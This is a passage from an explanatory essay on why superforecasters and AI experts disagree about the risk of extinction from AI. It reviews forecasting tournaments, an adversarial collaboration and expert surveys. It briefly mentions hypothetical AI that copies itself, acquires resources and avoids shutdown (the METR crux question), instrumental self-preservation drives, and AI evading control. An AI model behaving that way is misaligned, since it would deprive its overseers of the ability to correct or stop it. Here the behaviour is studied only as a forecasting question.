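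Alexander thinks the tournament failed to produce agreement because many participants didn't know the arguments well enough. He writes that many of them "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before", perhaps including some of the AI experts, who might have worked on something like robot arms. He doubts that even a smart person can absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion alongside many other questions.

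McCluskey's account gives this some support. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had one success, with someone who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and they came to think the problem might be solvable.

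Superforecasters, who are generalists, misjudged AI progress more than the specialists did, as we would expect if the problem was a lack of knowledge. They expected the most expensive AI training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but by the summer of 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, a leak had put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

But knowing more about AI progress might not have changed the superforecasters' estimates of risk much. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in all areas, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, a third of the experts' estimate, which didn't assume AGI. So most of the gap must come from different views of what would happen once AGI existed.

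Alexander's explanation also implies that people would agree more after learning more. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants if they wanted to revise their forecasts, and most didn't. In a follow-up study that year, participants spent far longer on AI alone, but their views still converged little. Ignorance probably explains part of the disagreement about how fast AI would improve, but it doesn't explain the disagreement about extinction well.

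Alexander had a stake in the answer, since his own estimate of the chance of AI extinction was 33%, far above either group's. He admits that the tournament removed all his usual reasons for disagreeing with experts. He lowered his estimate to 20–25%, and said he didn't go lower because the arguments McCluskey reported sounded to him like ones he had long ago stopped taking seriously. It is fair to judge people by their arguments, but it is easy to go from thinking "they rejected the argument" to thinking "they can't have understood it", which would be the dogmatic dismissal that Ballantyne warns against. Alexander avoids this in the end, concluding that this was "a real, strong disagreement" and that the forecasters weren't stupid.

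### Did the pessimists choose to become experts?

Matt Clancy, an economist at the funder Open Philanthropy, had to decide which group to believe for his report on whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that new biology may help terrorists engineer deadly viruses. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from such viruses 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. Faster science could easily be a mistake if the experts are right, but given the superforecasters' forecasts, it is a mistake only for someone who values the distant future very highly. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

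One argument for doing so is self-selection. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, so the experts on that danger will be unusually worried, however serious it really is. Superforecasters, by contrast, have spent years finding out whether their forecasts were right and adjusting.

Self-selection can have a large effect on surveys of experts. Suppose that out of 1,000 young scientists, 900 think some danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone and 100 think it has a 20% chance. Half of the more worried group go on to study the danger, but only one in fifty of the others do. The field then has 68 members, of whom 50 think the chance is 20%. The median in a survey of these experts would be 20%, although the median among all the scientists was 1%. This can happen even if none of them reasoned badly.

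The tournament shows signs of self-selection. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard existential risk as one of the world's most important problems, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had advertised for participants on the movement's forum, in a post called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that the experts who were willing to argue with strangers about existential risk for months must have been unusually open to unconventional ideas.

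But the worried scientists in the example might be right. If 100 people noticed something that the other 900 missed, those 100 would also be the ones who went to work on it. Self-selection is a reason to give less weight to the number of worried experts, but not a reason to think that any one of them is mistaken.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title on short-range questions, and most things change little over a year or two, so the selection will tend to favor people who expect little change. If the experts' careers are a reason to suspect them of being too alarmed, this selection is also a reason to suspect superforecasters of being too calm.

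Forecasters with good records don't all agree with the superforecasters either. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at about 30%, while the superforecasters put it at 9% on a very similar question in the tournament. Alexander guesses that the Metaculus figure is higher because the site is popular with people who already worry about existential risk, which would make the gap another case of self-selection.

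The accuracy study gives mixed support to the preference for superforecasters. If years of feedback had given them better judgement on these subjects, they should have beaten the experts on the 38 questions, but they didn't. Self-selection fits the climate results, since people who study green technology may be more hopeful about it than most. It fits the AI results less well, because we might expect people drawn to AI by enthusiasm to overestimate its progress, and the experts underestimated it.

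A better test would be to recruit a group of experts who mostly don't study existential risk. If self-selection produced much of the gap, the gap should be smaller with this group.

### The gap in 2026

The institute has since recruited such a group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and surveys the same people every month. It launched the panel in November 2025, after a first survey that summer. The members include more than 330 computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

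In late 2025 the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026 the difference had partly reversed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when each group expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. When asked what year most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, if ever, experts said 2050 and superforecasters said 2047.

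The panel also rated how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the gap between the experts' average and the superforecasters' fell from 0.36 points to 0.17. Both averages rose, but the superforecasters' rose about twice as much.

Superforecasters are no longer clearly less worried than experts about harm from AI, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that, in a survey of May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the institute's highlights give only the experts' medians, 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses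 rapidly. An event that kills 50 people is also very different from extinction, so we can't conclude that the eightfold gap of 2022 has closed.

Some of the superforecasters' caution remains. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters expected rapid progress to make a smaller difference.

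We would expect this narrower gap if self-selection had widened the earlier one, but the latest surveys also asked different questions and came four years after the tournament, during which AI progressed rapidly. The institute could separate these causes by asking the whole panel the tournament's extinction question in its original wording.

### How accurate have the newer forecasts been?

Both groups have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The model solved only five of 15 problems, so a couple of lucky answers would have made a big difference. But the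 same thing happened with METR's measurements of task length. In spring 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR announced that a model could do tasks of just over three hours.

The error was largest in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

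Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

This is evidence against dismissing the company heads' forecasts because of their financial interests. They may have wanted people to believe that AI was advancing fast, but they had also seen models that the public hadn't, and over this period their information seems to have mattered more than any bias. Still, someone who predicts rapid progress whatever the evidence will be right whenever progress is rapid. We would need to see how the same people forecast during a slowdown before giving them much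 credit for judgement. Benjamin Todd isn't a neutral scorer either. He argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, though he also reports that his own forecasts were too low. On one mathematics benchmark he forecast 32% by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September.

Forecasters have done better in some cases. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares survey forecasts of benchmark scores at the end of 2025 with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple tasks done on a computer, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. So people can forecast AI about a year ahead with moderate success, but even here the clear errors were underestimates.

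Forecasters knew about the earlier errors and still erred in the same direction, which looks more like a bias than the errors of 2022 did. But experts and superforecasters share this bias, so it can't explain why they disagree. The errors were also in forecasts of the speed of AI progress, and nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of extinction.

The next large batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

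## What did sceptical and concerned forecasters learn by working together?

After the 2022 tournament failed to bring superforecasters and experts closer together, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, a single subject and much more discussion. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people with opposing views work together to find out what divides them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptical and 11 concerned forecasters spent eight weeks discussing whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study also appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

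### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for explaining their forecasts well and cooperating with others. For the concerned group, the researchers asked staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, for names. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. They expected everyone in this group to give a probability above 10%.

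A collapse counted as an existential catastrophe only if it kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

Before the discussions began, the sceptics read essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in if people became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

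The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This reduced the ratio between the two medians from 250 to about 167.

Even this small movement had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of new attention to AI risk from governments and the public. That attention arose outside the study, when GPT-4 had just come out. A fourth had learned that *Homo sapiens* was less clearly to blame for the extinction of other human species than they had thought. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change.

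Some of the sceptics' reasons for changing their forecasts suggest that their very small numbers weren't precise. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Another, who had started at 0.000001%, thought they had about an even chance of changing their mind within seven years, and would almost certainly become more worried if they did. They concluded their forecast must be too low. This was good reasoning, because a consistent forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. They multiplied the forecast by ten, then changed it again "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

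Noise of this kind can't explain the gap between the groups, though, because the gap remained in a second round of questions. The researchers picked the sceptics for their low forecasts in 2022, and in 2023 the sceptics' median was still only 0.10%, even though the new question counted permanent collapse as well as extinction.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues organised their results around four hypotheses about why the two sides disagreed. The first was that they hadn't engaged enough or didn't understand each other's arguments. Scott Alexander had suspected that this explained the disagreement in the tournament.

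To test this, the researchers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both groups cited the claims that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. Their accounts of the concerned case also had a lot in common, including the speed of AI progress, the competition that makes developers careless, and the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend).

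The sceptics' summary omitted an important argument made by the concerned group, that human survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed the omission. The argument is close to the centre of the disagreement, so the sceptics may have understood the other side's individual points better than the assumption that connected them.

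Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first hypothesis "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because they compared the lists of arguments themselves. In a stricter test, outsiders would have tried to tell a real sceptic's answers from a concerned participant's imitation. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, after participants had spent a median of 80 hours on the project, it is hard to believe that the sceptics stayed sceptical mainly because nobody had explained the danger to them.

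The forecasters' failure to converge isn't strong evidence that they were closed-minded either. People should change their forecasts in response to an argument only if they learn something new from it, and many of these forecasters had heard the main arguments before. Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects often keep their views too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study by Calvin Isch, Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock, covered 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed and 24% that nobody's had, while 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated". Those scholars had collected new data together, which the AI forecasters could not do for the year 2100.

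### Would events by 2030 settle the argument?

The second hypothesis was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, the disagreement should shrink once both sides could see what had happened.

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to answer, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and what their probability of an existential catastrophe would be if it were. The researchers then calculated what each participant's probability of catastrophe would have to be if the answer were no.

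They rated each question by its "value of information", which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show some dangerous behaviour by 2030. If it does, her forecast will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her forecast will fall to 15.7%. This question would be a fairly good crux for Alice, because either answer would move her noticeably and neither is very unlikely. A question would be almost useless if a yes would move her to 90% but had only a one in a million chance of happening.

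Several popular topics turned out not to be cruxes. The median participant on either side would not have changed their forecast on learning whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year until 2030, or whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them. The sceptics were also twice as likely as the concerned group to expect AI to solve one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics by 2030 (20% against 10%), but a solution would have made almost no difference to the median sceptic's estimate of the risk. On this question, then, a failure to foresee progress does not explain the sceptics' estimate.

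The sceptics cared more about demonstrations of harm. For example, their median forecast would have risen from 0.1% to about 1% if an AI swung an election on its own initiative. They thought this was very unlikely by 2030, so they didn't expect to learn much from the question.

The sceptics named few events likely to change their minds by 2030. This isn't a sign of stubbornness, because someone with a very low forecast can't consistently think they are likely to become much more worried. For example, someone who gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe can't think there is more than a 10% chance that their forecast will later reach 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

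### How much would the best crux narrow the gap?

The researchers also wanted to know which answers would bring two people's forecasts closer together. They calculated this "value of discrimination" for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

The most useful question was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate autonomously, meaning that they could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Counting both the quick version and the longer one, this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the runner-up was best for seven.

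The researchers illustrate the calculation with the pair for whom the question had the median value. Blake (the sceptic) and Yael (the concerned participant) are pseudonyms.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR or a similar group finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability if it finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
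| Probability if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To work out the expected gap, the researchers needed a single probability for the finding. They converted both estimates into odds, which are 0.176 for Blake and 0.460 for Yael. They multiplied these and took the square root, which gives odds of 0.285, or a probability of 22.17%. The expected gap is therefore:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

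Learning the answer would reduce the gap by about one point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues give a slightly different result, an expected gap of 21.48 points and a reduction of 5.35%. The difference seems to arise because they measure disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale. They use it because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. By that measure, the disagreement between Blake and Yael shrinks by about 5.3%, and reducing 22.7 points by 5.35% gives their 21.48, apart from rounding.

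By either calculation, the best crux leaves about 95% of the disagreement in place. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more than before, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. The gap would narrow only if METR didn't find them, because Yael would then become less worried.

Blake and Yael would disagree about whether to expect the gap to narrow. Using Yael's 31.5% probability that METR will find something, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to become less worried on average. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, so all of the expected convergence comes from Blake's greater confidence that METR will find nothing.

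The same question removes more of the disagreement between two people when they differ more about what METR will find. Flint, a sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned forecaster, gave it 55%. Learning the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement by the researchers' measure.

However, people might disagree about what a positive answer meant. It would have made some concerned participants less worried, because it would show that testing works well enough to catch dangerous models. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the criteria confusing and thought one of them was much harder to meet than the others.

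Some answers would increase disagreement. One question asked whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their own probability of catastrophe had halved. Riley's probability of catastrophe was 30%, and would fall to 15% if this happened and rise to 33.8% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought this outcome was unlikely, so they expected to end up about 33 percentage points apart instead of 30.

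No single question explains much of the disagreement, but the study can't rule out that several together would. Nobody forecast what they would think if, for example, METR found dangerous abilities and an AI also swung an election. Some of the 2030 questions may already have answers, but most were still years from their deadline when the study ended.

### Do they agree about the longer run?

According to the third hypothesis, the two sides expected different things to happen after 2030. This had more support.

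Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought "powerful AI" would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% and 88% respectively. The researchers defined it as AI that is better than humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

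The sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might take much longer to master physical work than computers take to master thinking. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%. James said their view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

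One participant suggested asking about a wider range of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
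| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Over a thousand years, the two groups are almost equally pessimistic. The journal article's abstract, on the Wharton School's page about Philip Tetlock, describes the same pattern. The two groups' estimates were closer for later centuries, and for 2500 onwards both gave extremely bad outcomes a 30–40% chance.

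This makes it difficult to say that the sceptics are simply in denial about AI. A person who couldn't face the idea of an AI disaster would not give it a 30% chance. The median sceptic also gave a 4% chance to a future in which people use AI to make life miserable, for example through worldwide surveillance, while the median concerned participant gave it 2%. Wishful thinking might still lead sceptics to expect the danger in later centuries rather than dismiss it, because a disaster in the year 2600 is easier to contemplate than one that kills your children. The study has no evidence about whether this happened.

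The groups also agreed less than the two totals suggest, because those totals combine many different outcomes and the groups remained far apart on the worst of them. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that powerful AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The gap remained large when the question did not require extinction. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among sceptics.

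Even when people expected the same event, they could disagree about what it meant. The researchers asked how economic growth of more than 15% in a single year by 2070, far above anything in modern history, would affect the chance of a catastrophe. Ten participants said it would raise the chance, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would prove that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people had learned to control it. Concerned participants were split six to five, so the disagreement wasn't only between the two camps.

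### Which claim is extraordinary?

The fourth hypothesis was that the disagreement came from broader differences in how people think about the future. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary.

Both groups appealed to base rates but chose different reference classes. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humanity would end this century after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They thought the extraordinary claim was that people would go on living safely beside machines much cleverer than themselves.

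Teshi, a concerned participant, described how this leads to different calculations. Sceptics tend to treat extinction as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all happen first. Someone must build a superintelligent AI, it must acquire dangerous goals, people must fail to stop it, and it must manage to kill everyone. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%.

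Concerned forecasters tend to treat survival as conjunctive, meaning that several things must all go right. For example, researchers must solve alignment, companies must use the solution, governments must stop reckless competitors, and all of this must happen in time. If each of these four steps has a 50% chance, the probability of survival is about 6% and the probability of extinction is about 94%. Extinction is disjunctive, because any one failure is enough to cause it.

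The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so the choice between the two lists depends on whether the steps are really necessary and whether one makes the next more likely. In the sceptics' calculation, an AI clever enough to be called superintelligent might also be good at evading control and at killing people. If the first step has a 50% chance and each of the others has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the probability of extinction is about 26%, close to the concerned group's starting median. In the concerned group's calculation, a government that took the danger seriously might also make companies use safer methods, which would raise the chance of survival above 6%. There may also be ways to survive that aren't on the list, such as AI turning out to be harmless without much effort.

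The two sides also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Sceptics tended to reply that the future rarely follows such theories, and they wanted to see an AI actually behave this way. Blake mentioned Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, as an earlier case of people scaring themselves with theories.

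This may be why the collaboration had so little effect. Heterodox Academy, which promotes open debate in universities, says in its guide to adversarial collaborations that they probably work less well when the two sides don't agree on what evidence is valid. In the study of political rigidity described earlier, psychologists from rival camps could agree on how to measure whether people change their minds. Here, the sceptics wouldn't accept theory in place of observations, but the concerned group didn't think it was safe to wait for observations.

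One reader of the institute's announcement suggested that the concerned side may use longer arguments because it has to explain why the future will break with the past, while sceptics can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out. Another reader agreed but thought this was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. That is a good reason to be cautious about the concerned side's arguments, but a weaker reason for a forecast as low as 0.1%, since the history that sceptics rely on includes no case of humans living alongside smarter machines.

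### Whose change of mind would count?

Each group's most informative question about the years up to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI rose to 5% or more, the median sceptic's forecast of a catastrophe would rise to 1%. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%.

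Each group expected to learn more from its own side's experts changing their minds than from the other side's experts doing so. The researchers scored each question as a percentage of the most a person could learn, which is what they would learn from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. A change of mind among superforecasters scored 1.15% for the median sceptic and 0.43% for the median concerned participant. A change of mind among alignment researchers scored 2.43% for the median concerned participant and 0% for the median sceptic.

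Rosenberg and colleagues think trust in other people's judgement is a more likely explanation for this than tribal loyalty. If someone whose judgement you trust changes their mind, they have probably seen surprising new evidence that would persuade you too, whereas someone you think reasons badly might change their mind for bad reasons.

The questions also weren't equally good tests of trust. The one about superforecasters imagined their estimate rising more than tenfold, while the one about alignment researchers imagined theirs only halving. Someone who was never worried also learns little from hearing that worried people have become less worried. A better test of sceptics' trust in alignment researchers would be to ask what they would think if those researchers predicted a dangerous event that then happened.

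People still need a reason for trusting their own side's judgement. Superforecasters can cite their accuracy on short-range questions, and alignment researchers can cite their knowledge of the subject. Neither reason assumes an answer about extinction. Gus, a sceptic, said of the alignment researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me", and added that it would depend on why they changed their minds. Objecting to someone only because they think differently about AI comes close to what Christensen calls question-begging. A group that learns mainly from its own members will also find it hard to discover a bias that they all share.

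### Accusations of bias among the participants

Some participants attributed the other side's forecasts to bias. Blake wrote that concerned participants found it much easier to imagine AI futures that end in disaster than harmless ones, and that this "bias towards catastrophe" had distorted their forecasts. Blake also complained that they spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity".

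The first of these is a version of the availability charge. Researchers could test it by asking people on both sides to describe as many good and bad futures as they can, then checking whether those who think of more bad ones also forecast a higher risk. But Blake's evidence that the forecasts were distorted was that they didn't match "the actual risk", which is what the two sides disagreed about.

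When the survey asked for the other side's best arguments, Blake easily made an equally good accusation against the sceptics without believing it, saying that they were "too anchored on irrelevancies like base rates and slower timelines". The researchers themselves describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world changes slowly.

A reader of the announcement made a stronger argument about motives. If people who work on AI safety are right, they may be among the most important people in history, which gives them a reason to want the danger to be real. Superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate to 2% or 3%. This argument doesn't assume any answer about AI, so it avoids the circularity in Blake's charge, but it shows only that a motive exists. All six of the concerned participants who changed their forecasts became less worried, including one who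 went from 60% to 30%. That would be surprising if their forecasts depended entirely on a wish to be important, though the wish might still have raised their initial estimates.

The researchers don't claim to know how much bias contributed. They write that the lack of convergence raises the question of how far beliefs about AI come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. They cite Kunda's work on motivated reasoning for the last possibility, but they didn't measure motives or test whether social incentives affected the forecasts.

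The two groups may also have differed in personality. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, so they may have been more conscientious. Early readers of the report suggested that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences, but nobody gave the participants a personality test. The difference in conscientiousness could also come from recruitment, since the researchers had picked the sceptics partly for working well in the tournament.

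### How far do the results apply to other people?

With only 11 people on each side, a different choice of participants could have changed many of the results. The researchers estimated how much by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, with repeats allowed. A few questions stayed near the top of the concerned group's list almost every time. Among the sceptics, the order of most questions was largely due to chance, though the one about superforecasters changing their minds ranked above each competing question in about three-quarters of the samples.

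Participants were also unsure how future events might change their views. In one question, they considered two AI disasters, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median probability of an existential catastrophe after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median fell to 17%, which meant they now expected the disasters to reduce their concern rather than increase it. The concerned group had also expected several new AI policies to change their forecasts only modestly, yet some of them became considerably less worried during the study when politicians merely began to pay attention.

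The researchers also chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how far apart forecasters usually are, or whether people with moderate views would have persuaded each other. Nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were domain experts, so a difference between the groups might come from their opinions about AI or from their training. For example, superforecasters might distrust long theoretical arguments on every subject, including ones where they expect disaster. A study with concerned superforecasters and a larger number of sceptical AI researchers could separate these explanations.

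The researchers would also like to repeat the exercise on a different subject. One reader pointed out that people who trust long theoretical arguments only about AI may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. If they also trust such arguments about other subjects, they may still be wrong, but it would be harder to blame their forecasts on an attachment to AI risk.

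## What else differs between people who disagree about AI risk?

Concerned and sceptical forecasters may know different things, make different assumptions about how technology changes the world, or understand the same question differently. Any of these could lead two unbiased people to disagree, so anyone who attributes a forecast to bias needs to consider them too.

### Do people worry more when they know more?

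Many people who build AI systems have never studied the arguments that AI could be dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines whether this could explain why some of them aren't worried. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part in the survey. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

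The respondents said how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, then rated nine statements about AI. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had only heard of it or didn't know it at all. People who knew it less well were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Scalable oversight, another of the ideas, means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

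Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. But a correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the ten safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that the risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. Suppose the safety researchers rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, and a typical person's rating was 1.3 points from the average. These differences would produce a correlation of about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference among safety researchers or among everyone else.

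We would also expect this correlation if concern leads people to study AI risk. People who fear AI read about its dangers, and some make a career of studying them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 for the research group AI Impacts and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Grace and her colleagues point out that thinking about the subject may improve people's predictions, but that worried people may also think about it more.

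Field's survey included a small experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Each person read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. If people are calm because they haven't heard the arguments, the warnings should have made them more worried than the article did. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that the warnings had any effect. This is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage. The 2023 collaboration provides better evidence, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their forecasts.

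People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the phrase means.

A sceptic could use the same kind of evidence to blame concern on ignorance. The more concerned people in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of the researchers who answered a question about other people's worries said these worries were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. But a weak correlation doesn't show that a course in statistics would calm concerned people, or that a course in AI safety would worry sceptics. A better test would be to follow students who had to take such a course whether or not the subject interested them.

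### Which claims do they disagree about?

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find the claims that divide people who argue about AI. They used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often last two or three hours. The paper's September 2026 revision covers nearly 500 episodes.

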